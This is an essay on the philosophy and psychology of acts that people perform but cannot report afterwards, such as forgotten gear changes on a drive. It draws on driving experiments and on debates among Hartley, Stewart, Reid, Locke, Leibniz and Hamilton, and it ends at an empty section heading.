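# Introspective access to one's own acts: control and intention that an agent cannot report or recall

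## What does it mean to act and be unable to report it?

People can usually say what they are doing without watching themselves do it. Someone tying a shoelace knows that she is tying it, but not in the way a bystander knows it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about the limits of this ability since the eighteenth century, because people also do complicated things, under their own control and often very well, that they can say nothing about afterwards.

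The standard example is a drive home. A woman leaves work in a car with a manual gearbox and takes her usual route, pressing the clutch and moving the lever several dozen times. At her front door she remembers joining the main road and parking, but none of the gear changes. The philosophers Gallagher and Zahavi tell a similar story in the first person, in which the narrator fumes about the day's meetings all the way home, then wonders whether he was conscious of his driving at all. Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, collected accounts of such journeys by questionnaire and found that they happen mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes.

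The woman's lack of memory doesn't show whether she decided on every gear change and immediately forgot each decision, or decided only to go home.

### From the act to the report

Before she can report a gear change, quite a lot has to go right:

1. She performs the act.
2. She is aware of it at the time.
3. She stores that awareness in memory.
4. The memory lasts until someone asks.
5. The question brings the memory back.
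6. She finds words for it.

A failure at any step in this series has the same result, that the person cannot report the act. Even whether the act occurred can be unclear. The lever certainly moved, but if the question is whether she *willed* the movement, then the act at issue is the willing, and there may have been none. At the other end of the series, a driver asked "How was the drive?" may not recall stalling, but would have remembered if asked "Did you stall at the new traffic lights?" And many drivers can show with a foot where the clutch bites but cannot describe it.

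Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, investigated whether people fail to report things because they never noticed them or because they forgot them, though they studied seeing rather than acting. In the last of their three experiments, 45 people drove a simulator up to a crossroads with traffic approaching from both sides. As soon as a driver began to pull out, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what vehicles were there. Sixteen drivers failed to mention an oncoming motorcycle. Eye-tracking glasses showed that five of them had never looked straight at it. The other eleven had, for about as long as they looked at motorcycles they did report. Robbins and colleagues suggest that some of these eleven saw the motorcycle and lost it from short-term memory, but they concede that people can look at something without taking it in. So the five seem not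 to have been aware of the motorcycle, while the eleven may have either missed it or forgotten it.

A true report of an act also doesn't show that the person was aware of doing it. Gallagher and Zahavi's narrator refers to "the actual driving I must have been doing". He infers that he drove from the fact that he and the car are both at home, and anyone standing in the street could have drawn the same conclusion. A driver can likewise give a true report of her gear changes without having been aware of them.

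### The terms

Everyday speech uses "volition" and "intention" loosely, so they are easy to confuse. A *volition* is the act of willing a particular movement or thought. If the driver wills a push of her left foot, the volition is the willing, not the push. An *intention* is a state that represents what the agent is to do and guides the action. The driver's intention to take the ring road lasts for half an hour and guides her past many turnings. Whether she also has a small intention for each gear change is disputed.

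*Control* means adjusting behaviour or thought towards a goal as circumstances change, as when the driver brakes earlier because the road is wet. Nobody doubts that she had control, because it is easy to observe from outside. *Attention* means selecting some information over the rest for further processing. She may direct it herself, as when she looks for a street name, or a siren may capture it.

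"Conscious" has two senses. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as when a labouring engine sounds a certain way to the driver. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, so that the driver can mention the engine, conclude that the hill is steep and change down. The forgotten drive is hard to classify under the second sense, because the sound of the engine may have been available for controlling the car but not for speech.

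*Introspection* is learning about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way not open to others, as when a driver notices that the car in front is starting to annoy her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists the time limit as one of three minimum conditions, along with the requirements that the knowledge concern the mind and that the mind be one's own. You may know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but you cannot know it by introspection alone. By that standard, the driver at her front door is trying to remember her gear changes, not introspecting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a similar distinction, drawn by the philosopher Maja Spener, between deliberately attending to an experience, being passively aware of it, and recollecting it. Spener argues that each has its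 own strengths and weaknesses. A driver may fail to recollect her gear changes and still have been passively aware of them, and asking her to attend to them would quite possibly change how she makes them.

*Privileged access* is access to one's own states that an outside observer with the same external evidence lacks. The driver knows which song is running through her head, but a passenger who has watched her for the whole journey does not. *Action-awareness* is an agent's awareness of what she is doing that does not come from observing herself. The driver knows that she is reaching for the lever while her eyes stay on the road. *Confabulation* is a sincere but false account of one's own act or the reason for it. The driver may sincerely say that she changed down for the bend when the engine note prompted her.

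### Four explanations

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890; chapter reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology), William James discussed four explanations for acts that a person cannot report, which cover most of the possibilities. His opponents held the first, that the perceptions and volitions behind habitual actions are unconscious. They reasoned that these actions remain intelligent, so some intelligence must guide them, but the person's consciousness is busy elsewhere. James replied that two other explanations would do. The person might perform the volitions consciously, "only so quickly and inattentively that no memory of them remains", or the consciousness might exist, split off from the rest. For habits, he rejected the fourth explanation, that consciousness is simply absent, because the cerebral hemispheres take part in them. But a few pages later, summing up a longer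 list of cases, he allowed that rapid brain processes with no ideas attached could produce results that resemble reasoning.

Suppose someone interrupts the driver just after a gear change and asks whether she was aware of deciding on it.

On the *automatic explanation*, she had no volition or intention specific to the unreported act. She intended to get home, and the sound of the engine triggered a movement that years of practice had linked to it. She should therefore have no decision to report, even if asked immediately.

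According to the *unconscious explanation*, there was a mental act, such as an intention to go into third gear, but it was never conscious, so again she should have nothing to report.

According to the *forgetting explanation*, which Dugald Stewart defended for practised performers, the act was conscious but left no usable memory. This explanation predicts instead that she would say she had just decided to change down a gear if she were asked soon enough, and that such answers would become rarer as the delay grows.

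The *divided explanation* holds that the act was conscious in a part of the mind cut off from the part that reports. Her spoken answer should be no, but she might answer yes through some other channel, perhaps in writing that she produces while talking about something else. If there is no such channel, her answers will be exactly those that the unconscious explanation predicts.

So the interruption mainly tests forgetting, and even there it has two problems. The first is that the question may come too late. In the motorcycle experiment, drivers who failed to report a motorcycle they had looked at had last looked at it about 2.2 seconds before pulling out, against 1.0 second for drivers who did report one, and they had made more head movements in between. If they saw it and forgot, then two seconds can be too long. When someone has nothing to report, a defender of forgetting can always say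 that the memory was even shorter. James wrote of conscious ideas "which the next instant were forgotten", and no experiment could count against him unless we know how long an instant is. The second problem is that the question may itself produce the awareness. The driver's hand is still on the lever when she hears the question, so she can feel the lever now and may suppose that she was feeling it all along.

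Osborn and Blackmore tested a more radical version of that worry. On Daniel Dennett's "multiple drafts" theory, there is no fact about whether the driving or the music was in the driver's consciousness until something probes her, and the answer depends on the probe. Seventeen people played a driving game while listening to a recording of *The Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Sixteen times in twenty minutes, a light on the screen or a buzzer in the headphones prompted them to say what they had just been aware of. If the answer depends on the probe, the light should have drawn more answers about driving than the buzzer. The difference was slight, with 74 of 128 answers concerning driving after the light and 70 of 127 after the buzzer. The study was small, and its null result does not refute Dennett. It does show that people often mention the driving when an experimenter interrupts them,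 as they did in 144 of 255 answers. But "about driving" is a coarse category, playing a game differs from commuting, and nobody asked the players later what they still remembered. Testing the forgetting explanation would require asking two groups the same question about the same act, one immediately and the other after a delay.

In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, volunteers drove the same deliberately monotonous simulated highway twice a day for five days. They reported mind wandering at 70.10% of the tones that interrupted them. After each such report, the researchers also asked whether the driver had been aware of wandering before the tone, which is a separate question from whether her mind was wandering. Neither answer shows whether a gear change made during the wandering was conscious.

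Asking people about their acts does little to decide between the automatic and the unconscious explanation, since under either one they may have nothing to report. Measuring their performance is more useful. Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) compared drivers of manual and automatic cars in busy city streets. Novices detected fewer road signs in manual cars than in automatics, but experienced drivers did equally well in both. Practice had apparently reduced the attention needed to change gear. Cooper and Strayer (2015), in *Hierarchical control and driving*, found stronger evidence of automatic control in steering. A second mental task made drivers worse at keeping their lane in gusty wind but better at it when there was no wind. If each small correction of the wheel needed an attentive decision, the second task should have made lane keeping worse in both conditions. This is good evidence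 that lane keeping involves automatic routines, but it does not exclude volitions that need very little attention, such as James's quick and inattentive ones.

Some theories are hard to classify. In *Does Familiarity breed inattention*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) describe a model in which a conscious "operating process" takes over only when an unconscious "monitoring process" fails to match the road ahead with stored patterns of familiar driving. A pattern of what a familiar road looks like does not by itself represent what to do, so it need not be an intention. By the definitions above, the automatic explanation could therefore apply to their driver on a familiar road.

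Suppose a mechanic has told the driver that second gear is failing, and she avoids it all the way home while thinking of other things. Something that represented the plan seems to have guided her hand, which would favour an unconscious intention. A defender of the automatic explanation can answer that the warning changed her habit before she set off, and it isn't obvious how to show otherwise. The disagreement is also partly verbal. According to *William James and the Unconscious*, James attacked a metaphysical doctrine that mental states are built from elementary mental units, but accepted much of what psychologists now call unconscious processing. His brain processes without ideas would count as unconscious in many modern textbooks. The substantive question is whether anything in these processes represented the act and guided it.

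### Aware of what?

The motorcycle is an object, changing gear is an act, and the driver also has a reason for that act. She might be aware of any one of these without the others.

The philosopher David Armstrong, quoted in Futility Closet (2019), describes a long-distance driver who suddenly "comes to" after miles of using the brake and clutch with no awareness of what he was doing. Armstrong argues that the driver did perceive the road, since otherwise the car would be in a ditch. But the driver was not aware that he was perceiving it or operating the car.

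Staying out of the ditch may be weaker evidence than Armstrong thought. In *Walking Without Awareness*, 53.8% of pedestrians were unaware of a signboard in their path, but none of them bumped into it. Vision seems able to guide walkers around something they cannot report, although walkers who saw the board and forgot it would give the same answer. Familiarity with a road does not dull awareness of everything on it. Charlton and Starkey had people drive one simulated route over twenty sessions, and none of them mentioned it when a large farm silo disappeared. But they had been told to look out for a Volkswagen Beetle, and the distance at which they spotted it rose from about 44 metres in the fifth session to over 140 in the tenth.

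People can also be aware that they are acting without recognising what they are acting on. *Failure to see money on a tree* describes a computer task in which people moved shapes around in a pile to find a target shape. They often moved the target without recognising it, and usually noticed just afterwards. Presumably they knew throughout that they were moving shapes.

These studies mostly concern objects, so they bear on the gear changes only by analogy. A driver who forgets a motorcycle in two seconds may or may not forget a decision as fast. The studies bear even less on her reasons for acting. She could be fully aware of moving the lever and still be wrong about what made her move it. Similarly, shoppers in research by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson knew which pair of stockings they had picked but denied that its position in the display had affected their choice.

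## Does a practised performer will each movement?

Eighteenth-century philosophers debated whether a practised performer wills each movement using the example of a harpsichord player, much as later philosophers use a driver. A good player can hold a conversation while performing from memory. If a friend asks her afterwards whether she willed her left thumb onto a particular key, she can't say. David Hartley thought she had not. Stewart, in *Philosophy of the Human Mind*, held that she had performed an act of will for every note and forgotten them all.

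### How the will drops out

Hartley (1705–57) was an English physician who wanted to explain all of mental life by association, the process by which things that have often occurred together come to evoke each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*, he held that any sensation, idea or other movement that has accompanied a movement often enough can come to trigger it.

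A baby's hand closes on a finger placed in its palm, a kind of movement Hartley called "originally automatic". After enough repetitions, the hand also closes when the baby sees a toy or hears the nurse say "take hold". Eventually a state of mind that we may call the will to grasp is enough to set off the movement, which is then voluntary. With more practice, the same movement follows sensations so slight that the mind is barely conscious of them and barely remembers them a moment later. Hartley called the movement "secondarily automatic" at that stage.

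Hartley's harpsichord player illustrates the second half of this process. As a beginner, she looks at each note and moves each finger with a separate act of will. Gradually the movements become associated with one another and with the sight of the notes, and the acts of will grow fainter until they are "evanescent and imperceptible". An expert can think or talk about something else while she plays, so Hartley concluded that no act of will comes between one movement and the next.

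Stewart quoted this conclusion but not the sentence in which Hartley qualified it. Hartley added that the facts show *at least* that no conscious volition intervenes, a weaker claim that someone who believed in unconscious volitions could accept. He also allowed that a secondarily automatic action becomes voluntary again whenever the person makes an express effort of will.

Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher whom Stewart thought a much higher authority than Hartley, came to a similar view of habit by a different route. He held that habit differs from instinct only in its origin, and that both work "without will or intention, without thought". He thought we often need no will to do what we are used to doing, though we need effort to stop ourselves. Wright (2011), in *Ideas of Habit and Custom in Early Modern Philosophy*, quotes Reid comparing this to a swimmer whom the stream carries along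 if he doesn't resist.

The two men meant different things by "will". Hartley used the word for whatever idea or state of mind sets off a voluntary movement, but Reid required more. Boeker explains in *Active Powers of the Human Mind* that Reid defined a volition as a determination to do something one believes to be in one's power, and that he thought nobody can will a thing without some conception of it. So for Reid, if habit works without thought, it also works without will.

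Reid may not have been thinking of musicians, though. Wright points out that Reid separated the habits he called mechanical from "habits of art", skills that practice strengthens. His chief worry was the bad habits that children pick up by imitation. A verbal tic is a better example of what he had in mind than a sonata, because nobody sets out to acquire a tic. Stewart treated Hartley and Reid as holding a single doctrine, and took the harpsichord example from Hartley.

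### The player slows down

Stewart, professor of moral philosophy at Edinburgh, dated his preface March 1792. He held that there is "an act of the will preceding every motion of every finger", and that the player's failure to remember these acts doesn't show that they never happened.

Stewart began with cases in which he thought everyone would admit a forgotten thought. In one, taken from Thomas Hobbes, someone in a conversation about the English civil war suddenly asked the value of a Roman denarius. The speaker's thoughts had moved from the betrayal of the king to the betrayal of Christ, and then to the money that Judas received. Stewart thought it quite likely that the speaker himself would have needed a moment to work this out. In another case, people who fall asleep in church can't repeat the preacher's last words, but they wake up if he suddenly stops. Something in them must have registered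 his voice, but it is much less clear that they consciously heard it, and the same example could be used to support unconscious perception.

These examples show only that forgotten volitions are possible. Stewart accepted that, but claimed that possibility was enough. He argued that if the known laws of the mind can explain habit, it is unphilosophical to invent a new one, and that the people who call habits "automatic" are the ones relying on a hypothesis.

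This is unfair to Hartley, because the law he relied on was association, and Stewart relied on it too. In Stewart's account, association brings each step of a practised operation to mind in turn, with a clear notion of the effect to produce, and the player then wills that step. In Hartley's account, a sensation or movement leads directly to the next movement. Hartley needs an extra kind of link, while Stewart needs a great many extra events, so it isn't obvious which theory is simpler. Both can explain familiar facts about performance. For instance, Hartley noticed that people can't play a tune backwards, which we should expect whether each movement triggers the next or association supplies the thought of each note in the usual order.

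Stewart's main argument is about speed. Even the fastest performer can choose to play so slowly that she notices and remembers a separate act of will for each finger. She can then speed up gradually until she no longer remembers them. Stewart saw only two ways to describe this. Either the fast performance works exactly as the slow one did, with volitions "too momentary to leave any impression on the memory", or at some speed she stops controlling the movements and an unknown power takes over, like the one that moves the intestines. He compared believers in the unknown power to a man who sees a slow projectile pass through every point on its path but won't accept that a projectile too fast to see does the same.

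The argument assumes that a process which speeds up gradually must stay the same process. A treadmill provides a counterexample. As its speed is gradually increased, people walk faster and then start to run, which is a different way of moving. The player's fingers may also change from one kind of control to another, or the volitions may disappear a few at a time, as Hartley's "less and less express" suggests.

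Slowing down might also create the volitions that she then notices. Similarly, you can take charge of your breathing now and decide on every breath, but you wouldn't infer from this that you were doing so before, still less while you were asleep. Some of Stewart's contemporaries would have inferred it, but he disagreed with them. The slow player shows that she can will each movement, so in that sense the movements remain under her control. It doesn't follow that she always does so. Hartley had already said that a secondarily automatic action becomes voluntary when someone makes a point of willing it, so his theory predicts what happens when she slows down.

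We have other reasons to believe that the projectile passes through the intermediate points, since one could hang sheets of paper along its path and look for the holes. Nobody had a comparable way to check for a volition.

Forgotten volitions and an unknown power are also not the only possible explanations. The unknown power was a real position at the time. In a footnote, Stewart quotes Bishop Berkeley, who reasoned that a musician's fingers follow rules, and that whatever follows a rule must come from something that understands it. If the musician isn't attending to the rule, Berkeley concluded, some other intelligence must be, perhaps the one that governs bees and spiders and moves the limbs of sleepwalkers. Stewart thought Berkeley's doctrine coincided with Hartley's and Reid's, but Hartley needed no such intelligence, because he explained the performance by the player's own training.

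Hartley distinguished striking one key at the sight of one note from playing a whole piece, which he called a "decomplex" action. The movements within a piece are more loosely connected than the parts of a single keystroke, so the player can use the same movements in any number of tunes. Hartley's distinction therefore allows a possibility that Stewart didn't consider, that she might will a phrase, or the whole piece, and leave the individual notes to training. She would be acting voluntarily in an ordinary sense without willing each finger movement. Psychologists who study typists and golfers have since looked for the level at which skilled people stop deciding.

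### Figures and equations

Stewart meant his example of an accountant to support the claim that a fast process has the same steps as a slow one. The accountant runs his eye down a long column of figures, gives the correct total, and can't recall any of the figures. Stewart says nobody doubts that each figure passed through the accountant's mind, since the alternative would be that he got the total by inspiration.

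He is right that every figure must have had an effect. If someone changes a 3 to an 8, the total goes up by five. But this shows only that the accountant took the figure in, not that he was conscious of it. Nor is it evidence about willing, because the figures are what he works from, not acts he performs. The matching claim about the harpsichord would be that every printed note affects the player, which Hartley also believed. A practised adder may also see a 7 above a 3 and simply take them as ten. If so, he isn't just going through a schoolboy's steps faster, and some of the steps he can't remember never took place.

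Stewart's algebra example involves no movement, so a chain of trained finger movements could not explain it. He had heard of several men with no mathematical education who could solve any simple algebraic problem but could not explain how. If someone asked such a man which number, added to half of itself, makes twelve, he would think for a little and say eight. Stewart called this direct proof that a person can reason his way to a fairly remote truth by a process he forgets almost as soon as he finishes it.

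Solving such problems correctly time after time requires some process that depends on the problem, but it doesn't follow that the process was conscious and then forgotten. These men found their answers "on a little reflection", so their steps can't all have been too quick to notice, as the harpsichord player's were said to be. Perhaps the steps were never conscious. Or perhaps a solver remembered them but had no words for them, which wouldn't be surprising in someone who had never learned algebra. He may have tried six, found that it made nine, and gone up to eight, without thinking that this counted as a method. Stewart had the cases at second hand, and he doesn't mention anyone stopping a solver halfway to ask what he was thinking.

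Stewart was surprisingly hopeful that practice could bring the missing steps back. He says that people who must explain themselves to others learn to slow down their thinking, and that studying the mind helps them make their arguments "an exact transcript" of the reasoning that first convinced them. But it is unclear how they would know that the transcript was exact. Stewart observes that a student often sees at once that a theorem is true and finds the proof only after some perseverance, so the proof may be new reasoning rather than what first convinced him. Stewart's remarks on literary critics raise the same problem. He says that when a critic correctly explains why a passage pleases us, we sometimes recognise our own earlier ideas in the explanation. Yet he admits that critics offer different theories of the same pleasure. If readers can recognise their old ideas in more than one of these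 theories, presumably some are recognising ideas they never had.

### The balancer

Stewart expected some readers to find this too hypothetical, so he described an equilibrist, a performer who balances a rod on his finger. The finger is never completely still, so the rod is always starting to fall, and the performer has to see each tilt as it begins and move to counter it. Some performers balance two or three objects on different parts of the body while standing on a wire. Stewart believed that the mind can attend to only one thing at a time, so he concluded that the performer's eye and attention must jump between the objects too fast for anyone to notice the gaps.

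This example also gave him a new argument against Hartley. The notes of a sonata come in the same order every time, so perhaps with practice each movement could come to trigger the next. But the performer's corrections depend on how the rod happens to tilt, which is never in the same order twice, so no fixed sequence could produce them. Stewart took these corrections to be direct evidence of acts of will that the performer can't recollect.

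This is his best argument, because it rests on something that a learned series of movements can't do. But in Hartley's theory, a sensation could also trigger a movement. If practice has linked the sight of a leftward tilt to a leftward movement of the hand, and likewise for tilts of other directions and sizes, the corrections will come in whatever order the tilts do. A thermostat, which has no will, also switches the heating on and off at times that nobody could have listed in advance.

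Stewart had a reason not to treat responsive correction as proof of volition. He denied that we will the vital motions of our bodies, yet the heart speeds up and slows down with the body's activity, and the pupils narrow and widen irregularly as clouds cross the sun. He therefore needed something besides responsiveness to distinguish the movements of the balancer's hand from the heartbeat.

He could point out that the balancer has to watch the rod, whereas nobody has to watch his own heart. The difference is real, and later evidence partly supports it. Cooper and Strayer's result for steering in gusty wind, for example, suggests that unpredictable corrections require attention. The balancer is certainly in control and almost certainly attending. But he may have only one intention, to keep the rod up, and his training may turn what he sees into movements without a separate decision for each.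 If the rod snapped and he decided to catch the top half, that would be a new act of will, and he would probably remember it.

The example also causes trouble for Stewart's account of memory. He explained the harpsichord player's forgetting by saying that we remember only what we attend to, but the balancer attends the whole time and still forgets. Stewart suggests elsewhere that attending to a thing means holding it in mind for a certain time and keeping other things out. The balancer switches between three rods too quickly to hold any of them in mind for long, which would explain the forgetting. But then it is hard to see why Stewart should call this attention in the full sense. His account needs both a brief kind of attention that is enough to guide the hand and a longer kind that is enough for memory, but he doesn't distinguish them.

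### Conscious but unattended

If a performer can will finger movements that she knows nothing about afterwards, the same may be true of other movements. William Porterfield, a physiologist who published in Edinburgh in the 1730s, thought it was true of our eyes, which always turn together. He thought we discover as children that pointing both eyes at one thing tells us how far away it is. In his view, the mind then makes it a law for itself to turn them together, and obeys the law so constantly that it can no longer do otherwise. He insisted that the movement is still voluntary, though we are no longer conscious of willing it.

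Porterfield said the same of the heartbeat and digestion. He thought a newborn baby sleeps so much because running its internal organs takes up its whole mind, and that as it gets used to the work, it has attention to spare for the world outside. Wright traces this view to the French anatomist Claude Perrault, who wrote in 1680 that long habit makes an animal resolve never to interrupt its heart. People in the eighteenth century associated the view mostly with the German physician Georg Stahl.

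Stewart rejected this comparison. He replied that the harpsichord player was conscious of her volitions as a beginner and only gradually lost the power to attend to them, whereas the vital motions have been perfectly regular since before we had any experience or could reflect on anything, and most people never find out that they are happening. This distinction is reasonable, although Porterfield would have said that a newborn is a beginner too.

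Stewart found Porterfield's general claim, that the soul can think and will without being conscious of it, inconceivable. He said that the mind instead wills without *attending* to its volitions, and so can't recollect them. On his account, consciousness is involuntary. We are conscious of whatever passes through our minds, but this has no immediate connection with memory. Attention is voluntary, and nothing stays in the memory without at least a little of it. Stewart took this distinction between consciousness and attention from Reid, and used it to defend the existence of the volitions that Reid had denied.

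Stewart offered two familiar experiences as support for this view. When two people talk to us at once, we can follow either of them and remember nothing the other said. Stewart argued that we must still be conscious of both voices, because we could have switched to the other speaker at any moment. The second experience is that people who lose their sight gradually come to feel finer differences by touch. He thought it clearly more reasonable to explain this by their learning to attend to slight sensations they had always had than by a change in the organ of touch.

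The example of the two voices shows that we take in something of the one we ignore, since otherwise there would be nothing to switch to, but not that we experience hearing it while listening to the other. Porterfield could say that the ignored voice produces an unconscious sensation that becomes conscious when we turn to it, and our experience would be the same. Stewart's remaining argument is that unconscious willing is inconceivable, as John Locke had said of thinking in general. This may be true by definition, if "volition" just means a conscious act, and Porterfield's view would then be ruled out. But that definition would weaken Stewart's case against Hartley, because the accountant and the balancer would be evidence of volition only if their mental acts were conscious, which is the point in dispute.

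William Cullen, who lectured to Edinburgh medical students in the early 1770s, also rejected Porterfield's idea of an unconscious will. But according to Wright, he taught that actions we at first feel ourselves willing come with repetition to happen "without any Sensation". He thought the feeling itself fades, whereas Stewart thought we only forget it. William Hamilton, John Stuart Mill and William James were still arguing over that difference in the nineteenth century.

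### Two thousand letters a minute

The objection that Stewart took most seriously was that his theory makes the mind work incredibly fast. Under the theory, someone reading aloud must perform a separate volition for every letter, and he says a person can pronounce about two thousand letters a minute, which means about one volition every 30 milliseconds.

He says that this number had been "found, by actual trial", but his source, a Latin medical textbook by James Gregory, is less definite. Gregory writes that the tongue can express four hundred words in a minute, "perhaps" two thousand letters. He seems to have counted or guessed the words and multiplied by five. Four hundred words a minute is also extraordinarily fast. At a more comfortable 160 words a minute, with words of the same length, there would be a volition every 75 milliseconds.

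Stewart gives no reason to assume one act of will per letter. "Though" has six letters but only two sounds. Gregory adds that many letters need several muscle contractions, so if every movement has its own volition, as Stewart says of the harpsichord, 30 milliseconds is too long an estimate for each act. If a reader can utter a whole word by a single act of will, the estimate is much too short, and there are only four hundred acts to fit in. Counting by letter may seem natural because children learn to read that way, but Hartley thought that adults no longer do this.

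The 30 milliseconds do not refute Stewart, because they measure the time from the start of one volition to the start of the next, and each could last longer if they overlapped. Stewart thought that we attend to one thing at a time, but he allowed that we can be conscious of many at once, so he could have given this answer. He preferred to say that the mind can carry on processes in intervals too short for us to estimate. He pointed out that people who accept that we judge the distance of objects by a rapid inference from the feeling and position of our eyes have already accepted mental acts as fast as his. That is a fair reply to anyone who believes in those inferences and thinks that they are conscious.

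Stewart's other reply was an analogy with the microscope, which revealed tiny things that hardly anyone would have believed in without seeing them. He suggested that better attention and memory might similarly reveal very short events, and that we would then find much more in the mind than we had supposed.

The microscope gives us good reason not to dismiss something merely because it is too small or too quick to notice, but no reason to believe in any particular thing of that kind. People came to believe in the creatures in pond water because they saw them, and others could look too. The nearest thing Stewart has to a microscope is slow playing, which replaces the fast performance with a slow one instead of enlarging it. A high-speed camera would come closer, but it would show only the fingers moving, not any acts of will behind the movements.

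The comparison with pond creatures fits Porterfield's view better than Stewart's in one respect. Nobody had seen the creatures before there were microscopes, and according to Porterfield, nobody is conscious of the will that turns his eyes. On Stewart's account, we are conscious of our volitions when they happen but cannot recall them afterwards. He argues that we forget them because memory exists to help us manage our lives, and a record of every finger movement would fill it with useless details. That is plausible, but it would explain equally well why we might not have the volitions in the first place.

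He needs a way to detect a volition before the performer forgets it, and at full speed that would be very difficult. Even a questioner who talked as fast as Gregory's speaker would take six tenths of a second to ask "Did you will that?", and by then the performer would have had twenty more volitions.

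## If an act leaves no memory, was it ever conscious?

A century before Stewart, John Locke argued against the Cartesian view that the soul always thinks, even in the deepest sleep. People often wake with no thoughts to report, so a Cartesian had to say either that the sleeper thought without being conscious of it or that he was conscious of it and forgot. Locke rejected both explanations in Book II, chapter 1 of the *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He said that anyone who believes in thoughts we aren't conscious of may as well believe that a man is always hungry but doesn't always feel it. He also found it very hard to conceive that a soul could be thinking at one moment and that the man, awake the next, could recollect none of it. Such thinking also seemed useless to him, since a soul that kept none of its thoughts would be little better than a mirror, which retains none of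 the images it receives.

Locke's charge of uselessness doesn't apply to Stewart's volitions, because each of them was supposed to move a finger. But Locke also wanted better proof than somebody's assertion, and he suggested waking a man from a sound sleep and asking him what he was thinking of just then. If the man is conscious of nothing, anyone who assures him that he was thinking must be, in Locke's words, "a notable diviner of thoughts".

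### Small perceptions

Leibniz answered Locke in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in about 1704 but not published until 1765. He agreed with the Cartesians that the mind is always active, but denied that it is conscious of everything it does. He used *perception* for any state in which the mind represents something, and *apperception* for the consciousness of a perception. In his view, we have countless perceptions too small or too monotonous to notice.

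Leibniz's best-known example of unnoticed perception is the roar of the sea. He argued that to hear the roar we must hear the waves that make it up, though nobody would notice any one wave alone. If a single wave had no effect on the mind, a hundred thousand waves would have none either, since a hundred thousand zeros add up to zero.

James's reply to this argument in *The Principles of Psychology* is hard to improve on. He pointed out that a pound weight may tip a balance that an ounce doesn't move at all. Each wave no doubt affects the nerves in a way that helps cause the sensation, but James saw no reason to call that effect a perception. Leibniz might have answered that by "perception" he meant just a state that carries information about a wave, though he would not have agreed that it was only a state of the nerves.

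Leibniz had a separate argument that some thoughts must be unconscious. Suppose that being conscious of a thought means having a second thought about it. If every thought had to be conscious, the mind would have to reflect on each reflection and would never get on to anything new. The argument is valid, but Locke could reject the supposition and say that consciousness of a thought is part of the thought itself.

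Leibniz also noticed that if someone draws our attention to a noise just after it has happened, we may realise that we heard it. He concluded that we had perceived the noise without being aware of it, and became aware of it a moment later. Stewart would have said that we were conscious of the noise all along but hadn't attended to it.

### Ben Lomond and the Prussian schools

Few British philosophers took Leibniz's side until Sir William Hamilton, who wrote his lectures in 1836 when he became a professor at Edinburgh. Francis Bowen of Harvard later condensed them, in Hamilton's own words, as *The Metaphysics of Sir William Hamilton*. Hamilton believed that the mind contains a great deal it isn't conscious of, including ordinary knowledge we aren't using, such as a language, and things that come out only in fever, madness or sleep. The Comtesse de Laval, for example, talked in her sleep in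 words that neither she nor her servants could understand. A nurse from Brittany recognised them as Breton, which the Comtesse had spoken as a small child and lost. Hamilton's boldest claim was that ordinary conscious thought also depends on mental activity that we never notice and know only by its effects.

In one of his examples, Hamilton thought of the hill Ben Lomond and, immediately afterwards, of the Prussian system of education. He could see no connection until he recalled that he had met a German on the summit on his last visit. He says the missing links were "undoubtedly" the German, Germany and Prussia. He compared them to the middle balls in a row of billiard balls, which stay where they are while passing a blow from one end to the other. Stewart would have said that the links were conscious for an instant, as he did about the man who asked the value of a denarius.

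The example doesn't favour either of them. Hamilton found the links by working out afterwards what could join the two thoughts, as a friend who knew about his holiday might have done. The links may have played no part, and he may have thought of Prussian schools for some other reason.

Hamilton nevertheless gave four reasons for rejecting Stewart's view. First, he said that a conscious act with no memory beyond the moment is at least as hard to conceive as an unconscious one. If true, this gives neither man an advantage. Second, he said that perception involves parts too small to notice, so we should expect the same in the rest of the mind. This reason is only as strong as the argument about the sea. Third, he held that consciousness requires us to connect and contrast one moment with another, which we can't do without memory. Fourth, he argued that Stewart could explain the forgetting only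 by supposing that the consciousness was very faint, but that because memory is in direct proportion to consciousness, an act that leaves no memory can't have been conscious.

He may be right that consciousness needs some memory. To hear a note as higher than the one before, a listener has to retain the earlier note. But she needs to retain it only for a fraction of a second, not long enough to recall it later, so Stewart could agree. The claim about proportion fails for dreams, which can be vivid but soon forgotten.

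Hamilton himself had given a counterexample a few pages earlier. Oporinus, a printer from Basle, arrived at an inn after a day's ride and read a manuscript aloud to his travelling companion, a bookseller. When the bookseller asked about a word, he discovered that Oporinus was asleep. On waking, Oporinus remembered nothing of what he had read. Hamilton told the story to show that the mind can be active in sleep and leave no memory, and he took such cases as evidence that the mind is never unconscious. If Oporinus was conscious and forgot, then having no memory of an act does not prove that it was unconscious.

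Hamilton's theory of habit falls between Hartley's and Stewart's. He thought that a practised performer consciously wills the series of movements but not each movement in it, a possibility Stewart had overlooked. Hamilton explained this by supposing that consciousness has a shortest interval, just as sight has a smallest visible size. If six movements fit into one such interval, the performer is aware of them only as a whole, as someone looking at a distant forest sees green but no leaves. At Stewart's two thousand letters a minute, six letters take 180 milliseconds, so the suggestion isn't absurd. But it works only for fast acts. A gear change takes perhaps a second, yet the driver is no more able to report it afterwards than the harpsichord player is to report how her thumb moved.

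Hamilton's strongest objection to Stewart comes from reading aloud. Most people have read something dull aloud accurately while thinking hard about something else. If every letter needs its own act of attention, and the mind attends to one thing at a time, then the reader must shift her attention away from her private thoughts and back more than thirty times a second. Hamilton thought nobody could keep this up without fatigue or distraction. Stewart could lower the rate by allowing one volition for a whole word or phrase, but then he would be adopting Hamilton's theory.

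### Nerves instead of ideas

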